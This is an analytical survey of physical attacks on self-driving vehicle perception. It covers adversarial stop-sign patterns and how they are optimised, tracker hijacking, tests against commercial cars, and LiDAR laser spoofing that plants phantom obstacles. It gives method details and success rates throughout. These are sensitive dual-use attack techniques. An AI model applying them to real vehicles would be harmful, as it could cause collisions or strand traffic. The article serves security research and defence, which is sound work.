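# Physical attacks on self-driving perception and their effects on integrity and availability

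## How a flaw in driving AI becomes a harm on the road

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes using software that interprets sensor data. The sensors are usually cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. Neural networks do much of the interpreting, and it is well documented that carefully chosen changes to their input, some of which a person would hardly notice, can make them give a wrong answer. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

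In a laboratory the attacker can edit the image file, but on a road the attacker normally cannot reach it and has to change something the sensors will record, such as the surface of a sign, the shape of an object at the kerb, or the light that enters a lens. An attack is physically realisable if it needs only changes of this sort and no access to the vehicle's software. Such an attack does not always cause harm. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the vehicle will usually brake anyway, because later stages of the software tolerate brief errors. Other errors grow as they pass through those stages.

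### The driving pipeline

Most published attacks assume a modular design, in which each component does one job and passes its results to the next. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024), a type of computer security survey called a "systematization of knowledge", describes the standard parts. Perception comes first. Detectors pick out vehicles, pedestrians, lane lines and traffic lights in the sensor data, and a tracker links the detections from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. Localisation runs alongside perception and finds the vehicle's own position, commonly by matching live sensor data against a detailed map and combining the result with satellite and inertial readings. Prediction estimates where each tracked object is heading. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering, throttle and brake commands.

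The planner in such a design works from a list of objects and their expected movements. A phantom object, which the system reports although it is not there, appears in the list just as a real one would. The list also omits hidden objects, which are real but which the system fails to report.

At the planning stage, the effect of a detection error depends largely on distance and speed. In the test platform that Shen and colleagues built, the planner brakes for a stop sign once the sign is within braking distance, assuming a deceleration of 3.4 metres per second squared. That distance is roughly 26 metres at 30 miles per hour and 3 metres at 10. An error farther away doesn't change how the vehicle drives if it clears up in time. Processing time also matters. The platform runs detection, tracking and planning 20 times a second, and a vehicle at 30 miles per hour travels about 67 centimetres in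 each 50-millisecond frame. If perception took a full second, the vehicle would travel 13 metres before the planner received the result.

An error can also become more serious as it passes from perception to planning. In *SoK*, a later survey with the same short title that covers 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe how laser pulses can make a LiDAR report a vehicle where there is none. Spoofing equipment has trouble placing such a phantom within five metres of a moving car, where it would trigger hard braking at once. A phantom at middle distance is easier to produce. If it persists over several frames and appears to move, the tracker assigns it a speed, the prediction component extends its path across the victim's, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision. Zhang, Luo and colleagues drew up this qualitative analysis by hand from the literature, and they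 say it holds only if the vehicle gives the LiDAR more weight than the other sensors when it combines their readings.

Some vehicles replace the separate stages with an end-to-end design, in which a single network maps sensor data directly to driving commands or a path. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) classifies the lane centring of openpilot, a driver-assistance system for consumer cars, as end-to-end. Shen and colleagues' statement that such designs served only for demonstrations is therefore out of date.

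### How a tracker confirms and deletes objects

Much of a driving system's tolerance for brief errors comes from its tracker. As Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, the common type of tracker estimates each object's position and velocity, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter uses the estimated velocity to predict where the object should be in the next frame, then corrects the estimate with the detector's output for that frame. The tracker matches detections to objects by measuring how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap and choosing the best overall assignment.

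Two thresholds determine which objects the tracker passes to the rest of the system. The tracker adds a new object to its output only after the detector has found it in a set number of frames, which filters out false alarms that last a frame or two. It removes an existing object only after a set number of frames without a matching detection, so occasional misses do not erase it. Jia and colleagues use a recommended setting of 0.2 seconds for confirmation and 2 seconds for deletion. At 30 frames per second, that is 6 detections to confirm an object and 60 consecutive misses to delete it. Shen and colleagues applied the same rule at 20 frames per second, which gives 4 detections and 40 misses.

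Erasing an object that the tracker already follows therefore takes ten times as long as adding one. If an attack hides the object from the detector in a share *p* of all frames, and each frame is an independent trial, the chance that the detector misses the object throughout a given run of 60 frames is *p*⁶⁰. For *p* = 0.90 that is about 0.2%, for 0.98 it is 30%, and for 0.99 it is 55%. Jia and colleagues put the requirement at a success rate of over 98% and knew of no attack on detectors that reached it. The formula somewhat understates the attacker's chances, because a patch that works at one distance will probably work in the neighbouring frames too, and clustered misses make long runs more likely. An attacker can also avoid the deletion threshold by keeping the detector from ever finding the object, since the tracker then has nothing to delete.

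An attacker can even exploit the thresholds, in an attack that Jia and colleagues named tracker hijacking. The attacker removes the detected box around, say, a parked car and substitutes a similar box slightly to one side, close enough that the tracker still matches it to the car. The tracker then assigns the car a false sideways velocity. Once the detector returns to normal, the misdirected track continues without a matching detection for up to 60 frames, or two seconds, during which the system may report a vehicle cutting in. Meanwhile, the tracker treats the real car as new and doesn't report it until it has 6 hits, which takes 200 milliseconds.

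On 20 clips from a public collection of driving videos, attacks that fooled the perception system in three consecutive frames succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while attacks that ignored the tracker succeeded at most 25% of the time. The clips were recordings, so no vehicle reacted to the false tracks. The emergency stops and rear-end crashes that the researchers describe are plausible but were not observed.

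### Driver assistance and driverless operation

The consequences of an error depend on who or what is there to catch it. The engineering body SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, without a driver). At Level 2, the level of most systems in private cars when Shen and colleagues wrote, the software controls steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 3 drivers may look away but must take over when the system alerts them. Level 4 vehicles, such as robotaxis, need no driver within the areas and conditions they are designed for.

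In a car with driver assistance, a person who notices the error in time can press the accelerator to override a phantom obstacle, or brake for a hidden one. Nobody aboard a driverless taxi can do either. Its fallback is a safe stop, in which the vehicle halts when the software finds that it cannot continue safely. Shen and colleagues note that a remote operator usually takes over from there, and until that happens the vehicle stays where it stopped. The safe stop is meant to prevent collisions, but an attacker could try to trigger it to block a road.

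Driverless vehicles commonly combine several types of sensor and depend on detailed maps, whereas driver-assistance systems typically detect lanes by camera. A successful attack on a camera-based assistance system is therefore weak evidence that the same attack would work on a robotaxi, and vice versa, until someone tests it.

### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Computer security researchers classify attacks by the security property they violate, and Shen and colleagues adapted the three classic properties to the AI components of a vehicle.

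Integrity means that a component's output is correct and that no attacker has changed it. Losing it can have three consequences. The first is a safety hazard, such as when a detector misses the car in front. The second is a traffic violation, such as running a stop sign. The third is mobility degradation, in which the vehicle stays put because the detector reports a static obstacle or a traffic light appears permanently red.

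Under the paper's definition, a component is available if it can provide "timely and reliable outputs" to its "users", the other components that depend on it. A tracker's users, for example, are prediction and planning, which cannot work without it. An attacker violates availability by interrupting the messages between components, making the software hang or crash, or forcing the vehicle to fall back on a human operator, which stops the whole driving stack from producing output.

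Confidentiality concerns information that the vehicle holds or collects. Only two papers in the survey dealt with it. One showed how to infer a vehicle's location from its localisation software, and the other showed how to read its identification number from internal messages. Both attacks need compromised or malicious software on the vehicle's own computers, so neither is physically realisable. Confidentiality therefore plays almost no part in the physical attacks that researchers have studied.

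### Two gaps between a fooled model and a crash

A demonstration that some network misclassifies some image leaves two things open, and Shen and colleagues give each a name.

The *system-to-AI gap* lies between the physical change and the model's input. An attacker who knows which pixel values would fool a detector still has to find a real object or light that produces those values in the victim's camera, and there may be none. Whatever the attacker uses will also produce different pixels as the distance, angle and lighting change. Attackers usually address this by optimising a pattern over many simulated views, so that it works passably in all of them rather than perfectly in one. Zhang and colleagues describe the uncertainty that remains. An attacker prepares a patch in advance and cannot alter it as the camera's view changes; lasers and other lights are hard to aim at a moving sensor;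 and several LiDAR attacks rely on point clouds that researchers optimised in simulation, with unclear reliability on real equipment. Some attacks also require knowledge that an outsider is unlikely to have. One, for example, computes false satellite signals from the victim's own LiDAR scan. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, two thirds of the attacks were white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the model's internals, and fewer than a tenth were black-box, meaning that the attacker has no such knowledge.

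The *AI-to-system gap* is the difference between a model's error and its effect on the vehicle's behaviour. The tracker accounts for part of this gap. Distance also contributes, because a misdetection that ends before the vehicle needs to brake has no effect. Sensor fusion, which combines data from several types of sensor, widens the gap because an object that disappears from the LiDAR data may still appear in the camera image. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which researchers had tested against a system with fusion.

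Measuring the AI-to-system gap requires going beyond component-level evaluation to system-level evaluation. Component-level evaluation tests one part alone and reports a measure such as a detector's error rate. System-level evaluation tests how the whole vehicle behaves, in a simulator or on a road. It runs in closed loop, meaning that the vehicle's braking and steering change what its sensors record next. The results can differ sharply. When Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks on a simulated vehicle, all three fooled the detector very often, but two never made the vehicle run the sign.

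### What researchers had tested, and what has changed since

The survey by Shen and colleagues covers 53 papers from the field's early years, chiefly 2017 to 2021. Counting a paper once for each component it attacks gives 54 attacks, of which 96.3% targeted integrity, 3.7% confidentiality and none availability. Only 25.4% of the works, attacks and defences combined, included any system-level evaluation. For attacks on camera object detection, by far the most popular subject, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, every drone attack paper covered by an earlier survey included system-level tests. Cost is one likely reason for the difference, since a single self-driving test car costs $250,000 according to the survey, not including the test track and safety precautions.

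The figure for availability is no longer zero. Zhang and colleagues list latency attacks, which delay a component's output, against both camera and LiDAR perception. They also list research on how carefully placed objects can make a planner so cautious that the vehicle brakes or detours unnecessarily.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for papers in which an attack on a neural network caused the whole vehicle to fail. They selected 21 papers from 9,748 search results up to January 2024. They excluded studies that tested only on image collections, studies whose road tests only mounted a camera on an ordinary car, and studies that reported the network's error but not what the vehicle did next. They distinguish a *model-level attack*, which exploits a weakness of the network in isolation, from a *system-level attack*, which manipulates the vehicle's surroundings to make the vehicle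 violate its functional or safety requirements.

Eighteen of the 21 papers concern cars and three concern drones. Thirteen attack perception, seven attack end-to-end models, and one attacks planning. Most of the experiments took place in simulators, and most attackers knew the network's internals but nothing about the rest of the system. The definition of a system-level attack is also looser in practice than on paper. By the researchers' own count, six papers gave the attacker direct control over the network's input while the vehicle drives, for instance through malware, and three had the attacker tamper with the training data. A vehicle-level failure in these papers therefore does not mean that someone at the roadside could have caused it.

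### Wrong outputs that strand a vehicle, late outputs that crash it

If a phantom obstacle stops a robotaxi and keeps it stopped, Shen and colleagues classify the attack as an integrity violation because it changed what the detector reported. For the passenger and the traffic behind, however, the effect is on availability, because the vehicle no longer drives. A latency attack violates availability because the outputs arrive late, even if they are all correct, but it can still cause a collision.

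Their definitions make the two categories even harder to separate. A phantom obstacle arguably violates availability as well as integrity, because a false output is hardly a "reliable" one. They also count a forced fallback to a human operator as an availability attack, so the stranded robotaxi would move from one category to the other when the remote operator takes over.

Classifying attacks by component is still useful because it helps engineers identify what to repair. A detector that reports nonexistent objects needs different work from one that runs too slowly. But this classification makes the headline figure misleading. Four of the papers that Shen and colleagues count under integrity describe attacks meant to immobilise the vehicle, so at least 7% of the attacks in the survey already concerned availability when classified by their effect on the vehicle.

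This section separates two meanings of availability to avoid confusion. *Component availability* means a component delivers usable output in time for the parts that depend on it. *Vehicle availability* means the vehicle can continue its route. An attack can destroy either one and leave the other intact. The table shows which property is violated in the component and the outcome for the vehicle.

| Property violated in the component | Collision | Immobility (loss of vehicle availability) |
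|---|---|---|
| **Integrity:** the output is wrong | Camera and LiDAR both fail to detect a specially shaped traffic cone, and the vehicle drives into it | Laser pulses create a phantom obstacle in the LiDAR data, and the vehicle stays where it is |
| **Component availability:** the output is late, missing or unusable | Fake detections slow down the tracking, and the vehicle hits another car | Perception delivers nothing usable, and the vehicle makes a safe stop |

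One attack can belong to both columns. In one case that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues collected, a laser changed the colour that a vehicle's software assigned to a traffic light. Depending on the scene, the vehicle ran a red light or made an emergency stop and froze. Other outcomes, such as leaving the road or the lane, have no column of their own, though many end in a collision.

The two examples under integrity and the one of slowed tracking come from experiments in the same collection of 21 papers, but the safe stop in the last cell does not. Every vehicle that froze or stopped in those papers did so because of a wrong output, usually a phantom, rather than a missing one. This is at least partly because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues excluded papers in which the attacker only blinded a sensor, reasoning that no neural network was at fault. Zhang and colleagues mention one physical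 attack that might stop a vehicle through a missing output, electromagnetic interference that can switch a LiDAR off.

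## Altered stop signs

An altered stop sign carries a printed pattern, either on stickers that cover part of its face or on a poster that covers all of it. People still recognise it as a stop sign. The attacker wants a vehicle's camera-based detector to miss it, which would make the sign a hidden object and might send the vehicle through the junction without stopping. This is an integrity attack, because the detector delivers its output on time but the output is wrong. (Other attacks make a vehicle run a stop sign by delaying its software, or steer a language-based driving model with words written on a sign.)

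Altering a stop sign takes little more than a printer, and researchers have tested this attack more often than any other on driving perception. They have also tested it in an unusually wide range of settings, from single photographs to simulated vehicles and production cars.

### The dispute over distance

The first adversarial examples were image files, which look the same every time a network reads them. As a car approaches a roadside sign, the sign grows in the camera's view and its angle and lighting change. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that this movement would defeat adversarial attacks on signs. A camera has a fixed resolution, so a fine pattern that is clear from one metre may blur away at five.

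In one experiment, researchers took 180 photographs of stop signs and used three standard methods to compute altered versions of the first 100, meant to fool a detector. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, roughly equivalent to viewing a full-size sign from a few metres. At the shorter distance, YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At the longer distance, it found 28% and 27%, so the alterations made little difference.

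The second comparison is weak because the detector already missed 72% of unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to reduce detection further. Also, none of the three methods was designed to make a pattern that works from several distances. The researchers recognised this, and their argument was milder than their title. They asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that fools a network from most viewpoints, and they expected adversarial examples to become "a curiosity with little practical impact" only if nobody could.

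### Optimising a pattern for many views

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, a method that most later attacks on signs use in some form. It searches for a change that makes a wrong label more probable on average across all the views the attacker expects, whereas earlier methods search for a small change that does so in a single image.

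Let *x* be the original object's surface, *z* the altered one, and *y* the wrong label that the attacker wants. Let *t* be a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or a change of brightness, drawn at random from a distribution *T*. The attacker looks for the *z* that maximises

E[ log P(*y* | *t*(*z*)) ] − λ · E[ *d*(*t*(*z*), *t*(*x*)) ]

where E is the average over transformations drawn from *T*. The first term is high when the network assigns the wrong label in a typical view. The second is a penalty for conspicuousness: *d* measures how different the altered and original objects look under the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of that difference.

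The computation repeatedly draws a batch of random transformations, applies them to the current pattern, calculates which small change would raise the average, and makes that change. Detail that helps at only one distance adds little to the average, so the search tends to produce features that work across many views. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object.

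For physical objects, they added camera noise and the printer's colour errors to *T*. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a baseball with an altered surface an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

These attacks targeted a classifier, which labels an image that already shows one main object. A vehicle needs a detector, which first has to find the object in a street scene, and a pattern that fools one may not fool the other. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reported that a standard detector reliably found altered stop signs that a classifier had misread in images cropped from the video frames.

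To hide a sign from a detector, the attacker replaces the first term of the formula. Lu, Sibai and Fabry did this by the end of the year in which they and a fourth author had written that there was no need to worry. They took the highest stop-sign score the detector gave any box in each training image, averaged those scores over all the images, and changed the pattern to lower the average. They printed three such patterns, stuck them to a real stop sign and drove past. All three had hidden the sign when inserted digitally into video. On the road, the first two only occasionally fooled the detector. The third, by far the most extreme pattern, was more effective, though poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

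In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues demonstrated an attack called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), and Chen and colleagues demonstrated one called ShapeShifter. According to Shen and colleagues, who later reproduced both, the RP2 team reported that its pattern hid an outdoor sign in 63.5% of camera frames within 30 feet, and the ShapeShifter team reported success at 11 of 15 combinations of distance and angle. These results showed that a printed sign could fool a detector from more than one position, but neither team tested how a vehicle would respond.

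### Why one missed frame matters little

An attack's success rate per frame overstates its chance of hiding a stop sign for the whole approach, because a vehicle records dozens of frames on its way to the sign. If the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability *p*, independently of the other frames, the chance that it finds the sign at least once in *n* frames is 1 − *p*ⁿ. For *p* = 0.9 and 30 frames (1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second), that chance is about 96%. Even for *p* = 0.98 and 60 frames, it is about 70%.

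The effect of a single detection depends on the tracker's thresholds for confirming and deleting signs. One detection resets the deletion count for a sign the tracker already follows, but it is not enough to confirm a new one. With *p* = 0.9 and 30 frames, the chance of four detections in a row is only about 0.2%, while the chance of at least four detections in any of the frames is about 35%. An attacker therefore does best with a pattern that works from the moment the sign comes into range.

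Real misses are correlated, because neighbouring frames look almost alike. If the attack succeeds or fails in blocks of ten frames, for example, 30 frames amount to only three trials, and the chance of any detection at *p* = 0.9 falls from 96% to 27%. For 60 frames at *p* = 0.98, it falls from 70% to 11%. But when the attack does fail, it fails for ten frames in a row, which is enough for the tracker to confirm the sign. In the 30-frame case, the chance of confirmation by four consecutive detections rises from 0.2% to 27%.

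The effect of an altered stop sign depends on where along the approach the detector misses it, which an average over the whole approach doesn't show. Finding out where the misses occur requires a vehicle that responds to what it detects.

### A simulated vehicle at five speeds

Shen and colleagues ran such a test on their simulation platform, using a straight urban road with a stop sign at a junction. They used 45 combinations of five speeds (from 10 to 30 miles per hour), three kinds of light (sunrise, noon and sunset) and three kinds of weather (sunny, cloudy and rainy). Their detailed results table shows changes of light and weather only at 25 miles per hour, so the evidence is fuller on speed than on weather. Each figure in the table averages ten runs.

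They tested ShapeShifter, RP2 and SIB, an attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019 as *Seeing isn't Believing*. They also used three versions of the vehicle's software. One estimated the distance to the sign from a map, another estimated it from the sign's size in the image, and the third combined the camera's detections with the map's record of the sign.

Hiding the stop sign from the detector did not always make the vehicle run it. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres. It made the vehicle run the sign in every trial at 10 miles per hour in two of the three software versions, but never at 15 or above. RP2 and SIB each hid the sign for 50 consecutive frames at 10 miles per hour, but neither caused a violation at any speed.

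Most of this is due to the tracker, which confirmed the sign at a distance, before the pattern worked well, and then kept it. To make the tracker delete the sign in time, the attacker has to hide it for two full seconds before the vehicle reaches its braking distance. With the platform's settings, that means hiding it continuously from about 12 metres away at 10 miles per hour, 20 metres at 15, and 53 metres at 30. ShapeShifter worked well within 10 metres, but over the last 30 metres it hid the sign in only 60% to 74% of frames.

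To check the simulator, Shen and colleagues drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times with a phone camera on the windscreen and compared the detector's confidence along the way with its confidence in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75, which supports the realism of the simulated images, at least for one attack at 10 miles per hour. The comparison did not test the simulated tracking and braking. Shen and colleagues had no working reproduction of SIB, so they removed detections at random at the rates that Zhao and colleagues had published.

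### Designing the pattern around the braking distance

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested earlier attacks at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, which are common speeds on roads with stop signs. They printed the altered signs at full size, placed them at the roadside and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of road, they measured how often a detector found the sign. They ran a simulated vehicle in closed loop and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match those rates. The vehicle's software included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and speed control from openpilot.

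The tests covered five pairings of attack and detector, with ten runs at each speed. The patterns hid the sign from the detector in about 45% of frames on average and 71% at most. None caused a violation at a speed where the vehicle stopped reliably for an unaltered sign.

The 71% figure is for RP2 against YOLOv2, an early version of YOLO, and it shows how a frame count can mislead. It is an average over nine stretches of road, and in the five farthest the detector never found an unaltered sign either. The same calculation gives about 66% for an unaltered sign. Between 5 and 10 metres, where the detector found every unaltered sign, the pattern hid the sign in only 10% of frames.

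Wang, Luo and colleagues traced the failure to the way attackers apply expectation over transformation. The attackers had sampled the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range, but as a car approaches a sign, its camera records more frames at small sizes than at large ones. The size *s* is inversely proportional to the distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at a given size falls off as 1/*s*². The researchers' first change was to sample sizes in that proportion, which gives more weight to small, distant views.

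The second change was to leave out distances that cannot affect the outcome. A vehicle inside its minimum braking distance cannot stop at the line even if it detects the sign, and beyond a certain distance the detector wouldn't find even an unaltered sign. Limiting the search to the range between these distances also makes an effective pattern easier to find, because the pattern has to work in fewer views. In a separate simulation, an RP2 pattern built for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 70.5% of frames on average, compared with 51.9% for one built for 30 to 416 pixels.

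The table gives the share of simulated runs in which the vehicle crossed the stop line. It omits speeds at which the vehicle also ran unaltered signs. FTE is an attack that Wei Jia and colleagues published in 2022.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
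| FTE on YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, the average rises from zero to about 70%. It reaches only 20% with realistic sizes alone and 28% with the restricted range alone. The 10% for YOLOv5 at 25 miles per hour also required an extra adjustment that smooths the pattern.

These vehicles failed more often at higher speeds, whereas the one that Shen and colleagues tested failed only at the lowest. The results are compatible because the patterns work best at different distances. ShapeShifter works best close to the sign, where a slow vehicle has to start braking. The redesigned FTE patterns work best beyond 20 metres, where a vehicle at 35 miles per hour has to start braking. A vehicle is most at risk when its braking distance falls within the range where the pattern works best.

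For the same reason, the finding that earlier attacks had no effect depends on how hard the vehicle brakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues quote braking distances of about 15 metres at 30 miles per hour and 20 metres at 35, which correspond to a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. They also tried the gentler 3.4 metres per second squared that Shen and colleagues used. At that deceleration, the original FTE pattern made the vehicle drive through the stop sign at 35 miles per hour in 20% of runs under one tracker setting and 50% under another. The redesigned pattern succeeded in about 98% of runs across all the tracker and braking settings they tried.

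Pedestrians were easier to hide than stop signs. The simulated vehicle hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with an earlier adversarial T-shirt pattern, and in 82% with the redesigned one. So although the earlier stop-sign patterns were harmless, printed patterns on other targets are not always harmless.

These results assume a white-box attacker who can also estimate how the vehicle brakes. The detection rates came from a phone camera on sunny days, and the vehicle's response to the signs was only simulated. The simulation treats missed detections within each stretch of road as independent, so the zeros for the original patterns may make the vehicle look somewhat safer than it is.

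### Production cars

Manufacturers keep their detectors secret, so an attacker who targets a production car normally has to work black-box. The usual approach is a transfer attack, in which the attacker optimises a pattern against an openly available detector and hopes that it also fools the one in the car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) contains the first claim of success against a commercial system. It reports that altered speed-limit signs, produced without knowledge of the car's software, consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions.

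Later commercial tests also tended to involve a single car model. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year. By agreement with the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One of the cars recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed-limit signs, and one recognises both.

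The researchers reproduced RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks whose inventors had shown physical transfer between models. They optimised each against two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns for each type of sign and 30 combinations of pattern and car function. They put up the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, drove each car past by hand at 5 miles per hour, and repeated every test three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when the driver needed it.

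Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. Both involved stop signs and the same car, the only one that recognises both types of sign, and both succeeded in all three repetitions. FTE failed on all four cars, although the paper that introduced it had reported success against an unnamed commercial model.

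The risk was less evenly spread than the overall rate suggests. None of the 18 speed-limit combinations worked, but two of the 12 stop-sign combinations did, both among the six tried on the vulnerable car. An attacker who can try several patterns needs only one that works, and every car of that model with the same software would presumably miss the same sign. However, the researchers' estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car the five brands sold, though the tests covered one model each from four of them.

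These tests did not directly measure braking. The researchers drove the cars themselves and watched the display, so an attack counted as a success if the driver saw no stop-sign symbol. In a car that only shows signs to its driver, a successful attack removes a reminder. The effect could be more serious in a car that stops for signs by itself, but showing this would take a different test. The attacks might also do better in ordinary traffic, because the test cars approached at only 5 miles per hour. At that speed a car needs over 20 seconds to cover 50 metres, against less than 4 seconds at 30, so the detectors had many more chances to find the sign.

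### Signs that stay in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues think part of the low success rate comes from a design they call spatial memorisation. To test for it, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted on the sign after it had been hidden for a minute. A stop-sign symbol stayed on the display until the car passed the sign's location, and a speed limit appeared when the car reached it. An ordinary tracker would have dropped the sign after two or three seconds.

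This memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. The researchers divide the approach into *m* segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorise a sign. If *d* is the distance at which the detector can first find the sign, *v* the speed and *t* the memorising time, then *m* = *d* / (*v* × *t*). An attack that hides a sign has to work in every segment, because one lapse is enough for the car to memorise it. An attack that creates a phantom sign has to work in only one. If *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the success rates in the segments, the overall rates are

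hiding: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

creating: 1 − (1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₘ)

With five segments and a success rate of 50% in each, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and creating about 97%. The formulas are rough because they treat the segments as independent and use the share of frames in which an attack works as the chance that it works for a whole segment.

When the researchers applied the hiding formula to printed signs they had filmed outdoors, RP2's white-box success rate fell from 56.8% of frames to 6.6% of approaches, SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%. For transfer attacks on six other open detectors, the average success rate of the three attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%, closer to the 6.67% from the real cars.

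Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six stop-sign patterns tested. The car that two patterns fooled does have memory, so those patterns must have kept the sign hidden throughout a very slow approach. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors and the open ones probably account for much of the rest, but nobody outside the companies can check. The signs stood on a rooftop where no map would show a stop sign, so map data cannot explain why attacks failed. For the same reason, the tests don't cover a vehicle whose map lists the stop sign, as a robotaxi's might.

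Judging by the formulas, phantom signs may deserve more attention than hidden ones. Per frame, SIB's white-box hiding attack succeeds about three times as often as its sign-creating attack. When memory is taken into account, however, creating a sign succeeds in 87.6% of approaches and hiding one in 45.1%. For transfer attacks, the figures are 64.2% and 12.4%. With memory included, refinements that help a phantom sign work at more distances add very little. One refinement raised RP2's per-frame rate by 22 percentage points but raised the modelled overall rate only from 98.2% to 100%. A phantom stop sign could make a car brake where following drivers do not expect it. Wang, Xie and colleagues did not try phantom signs on the four cars, so these rates are predictions from open detectors and the memory model.

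## Laser signals that add or remove objects in LiDAR data

In LiDAR spoofing, an attacker aims a laser at the sensor and sends pulses that the sensor records as reflections of its own light. The timing of the pulses determines whether the attack adds a fake object to the LiDAR data or removes a real one.

This technique can therefore cause both outcomes in the integrity row of the first section's table, because a phantom object can immobilise a vehicle and a hidden object can lead to a collision.

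### Distance from delay

A LiDAR fires a short laser pulse and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time *t*, the distance to the object is

*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. The division by two accounts for the trip out and back. An object 20 metres away returns an echo after about 133 nanoseconds, and a change of about 67 nanoseconds in the delay shifts the measured position by 10 metres. The Velodyne VLP-16, the model that most early studies attacked, has 16 lasers at different vertical angles and spins about ten times a second. After each shot it waits about 667 nanoseconds for an echo, which corresponds to a range of 100 metres.

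During that wait, the sensor cannot distinguish an echo from any other pulse of the same wavelength. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) explain in *You Can't See Me* that spinning LiDARs by default record only the strongest return from each shot, on the assumption that strong echoes come from nearby obstacles. A fake pulse that is brighter than the real echo therefore replaces it. If the real object is 20 metres away, a fake pulse that arrives 67 nanoseconds before the echo makes the point appear at 10 metres, and one that arrives 67 nanoseconds after makes it appear at 30.

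Adding and removing objects are largely the same operation, in which the attacker moves points along the sensor's line of sight. Moving enough points onto the road ahead can create a phantom object, and moving all of a pedestrian's points elsewhere hides the pedestrian.

To place points accurately, the attacker has to know when the LiDAR fires. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes two earlier approaches. Petit and colleagues recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back. This could only add delay, so the fake points always appeared farther from the sensor than the attacker. Shin and colleagues used the LiDAR's regular firing sequence to predict later pulses after detecting one. They could then time their fake echoes to place points closer to the victim than their own equipment.

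### A phantom car made of 60 points

Shin and colleagues could create at most 10 fake points, all in one horizontal line. Cao, Zhou and colleagues raised this to about 100 points, about 60 of them reliable, across a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. A real car just ahead can return up to a thousand.

Their first attempts to create a phantom obstacle failed. They recorded fake points from a stationary VLP-16 indoors and inserted them into LiDAR data that Baidu's Apollo team had collected on roads in California. They tried the recorded points unchanged, then placed them in 100 different directions around the vehicle, and finally tried 100 random shapes. Apollo's perception software did not report an obstacle in any of these tests.

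They then used white-box knowledge of that software. Apollo divides the ground around the vehicle into a grid of 512 by 512 cells and summarises the points in each cell by features such as their number and maximum height. For each cell, a neural network estimates the probability *p* that the cell belongs to an obstacle and a confidence *q* in the detection. A later stage discards anything that scores too low on either. The researchers rotated, shifted and stretched their cluster of fake points, within the limits of what the laser could produce, to minimise the sum over all cells of

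(1 − *p* × *q*) × *m*

where *m* is a weight that is largest at the spot where the phantom should appear. The sum is small when the network is confident that there is an obstacle at that spot.

Ordinary optimisation often got stuck because tiny movements of the cluster made the sum jump up and down. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3% across clusters of 20, 40 and 60 points. With 60 points, the attack succeeded in about 75% of 300 recorded frames.

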